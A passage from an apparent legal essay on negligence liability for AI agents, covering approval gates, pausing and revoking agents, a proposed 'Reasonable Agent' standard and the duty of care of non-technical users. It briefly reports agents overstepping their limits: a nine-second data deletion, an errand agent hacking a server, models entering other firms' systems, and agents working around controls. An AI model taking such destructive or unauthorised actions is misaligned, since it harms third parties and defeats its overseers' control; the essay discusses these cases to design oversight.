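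The faster and more permanent the harm, the earlier in this order the deployer's protection needs to come. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so an alert or anything after it in the order would have come too late to prevent it. For a negotiation that lasts all night, an alert may be enough if somebody is awake to receive it. Otherwise the deployer should connect the alert to an automatic pause. If a purchasing agent is paused by mistake, the wholesaler loses a few hours of ordering, but pausing an agent that manages hospital patients could be dangerous, so its deployer has to pay for somebody to take over.

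*Acting with AI* would require an agent to describe what it plans to do and get approval before every high-risk step, including any that involves significant money. It also notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask before certain technical steps, such as running a command. Those may not be the steps that matter to a court, such as making a large financial commitment or accusing a named person. A single permission given during set-up is also of little use for an agent that starts itself on a schedule for weeks.

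A gate works better if the approver has to think. Htin cites a proposed sentencing system in which judges would write down their reasoning before seeing the computer's risk score. Similarly, the stock manager could enter a fair price for the rice before seeing the agent's proposed price. Forty such questions a week, or eight per working day, is tolerable, but two thousand a week would not be.

Pausing an agent stops its loop and preserves its memory, which investigators will want. Revoking its credentials cuts off access even if a copy of the agent is still running somewhere. Staff should normally pause first, but revoke first if the agent seems to be working around its limits. Neither control should depend on the agent's cooperation, much as a firm's trading kill function does not depend on the faulty program.

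People should carry out reversals themselves, because an agent that has just misunderstood its task is a poor choice to fix the damage. They also need to check the agent's work while it can still be reversed, so if the wholesaler's contracts let it cancel any purchase within a week, somebody has to review the orders within that week.

Telling the victim about a break-in gives it a chance to limit the damage, as the bargee could have done on the *Anna C*. The importer could change its passwords, restore its system and warn its own customers, but perhaps only if it knows what happened. Two organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered did not notice until the company told them. Data protection laws often require notice when personal information leaks, and in the European Union a business generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The general law of negligence is less clear.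 The Restatement (Third) of Torts recognises a duty to limit a continuing risk that one has created, even innocently, but only a risk of physical harm. Since a telephone call costs almost nothing, the Hand formula would nearly always favour making it.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

*Acting with AI* combines several of these measures into a standard of care for developers, which it calls the "Reasonable Agent" standard. The name refers mainly to the AI system's design, not the deployer's conduct. A system meets the standard if it has confirmation gates, reveals its sources and uncertainty, regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keeps tamper-evident logs. The regular checks could include permissions that expire, a cap on the number of tool calls, or a second program that evaluates the work. Expiring permissions are especially useful for an agent that runs for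 a month. If its access to the payment card ended every Monday, the manager would have to decide each week whether to renew it.

The standard's main advantage is that a judge can apply it without understanding neural networks. An expert can examine the software and report whether it has a gate before payments, but that doesn't show that the gate works. The paper admits that people may get used to approving requests, that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm them and that checkpoints may encourage workarounds. It also says that nobody has yet tested the standard empirically. A developer could formally satisfy the standard with a gate that interrupts the manager 300 times a day. Courts should therefore ask for evidence of how many errors people catch at the gate.

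The paper also counts any action that affects a third party as high-risk, which is too broad because it covers nearly every email to a supplier. Suppose 500 of the wholesaler's routine actions are such emails. Approving them would cost $1,500 a week to prevent at most $5 of expected loss, and would tire the manager before they review the payments that matter. The standard needs a minimum level of seriousness, which can be set using the Hand formula.

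The standard is most useful to the wholesaler as a list of features to look for in a purchasing agent. The wholesaler should leave those features switched on. If the software firm offers no approval step before payments, the wholesaler can ask its bank to require a second approval.

### Users without technical knowledge

IMDA's group proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". Members worried that sorting users into many skill levels would be unwieldy, but noted that courts can still vary the standard, as they do between executive and non-executive directors.

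The English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) provides a strong argument against lowering the standard. A learner driver injured her instructor, and the Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. Her inexperience did not make the car less dangerous. The cloud provider in Alice's case could likewise argue that its servers were down for just as long as they would have been if an engineer had been running the agent.

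The comparison with drivers is weaker than it looks. Drivers need a licence and insurance, and the law can demand competence from them because it keeps most incompetent people from driving alone. Nobody has to pass a test to run an errand agent, and companies advertise these agents to people who could not pass one. The product's ordinary user is non-technical, so the group's proposal is closer to the usual standard of care than to an exception from it.

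Setting a payment limit and telling the agent to ask first took Alice almost no effort. She could not estimate the chance that the agent would hack a server, so the Hand formula would hardly require her to stay up and watch it as well. She would have a weaker case if she had removed the limit or switched off a clear warning, because people don't need technical knowledge to see that this is risky.

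The wholesaler should not get the same allowance just because its stock manager is not an engineer. A business can pay for advice, buy a simpler agent or keep doing its own purchasing. Alice also could not be expected to design a log or store it safely. That job belongs to the company that built her agent, and if the record of the hack is missing, a court should draw the inference against that company, not her.
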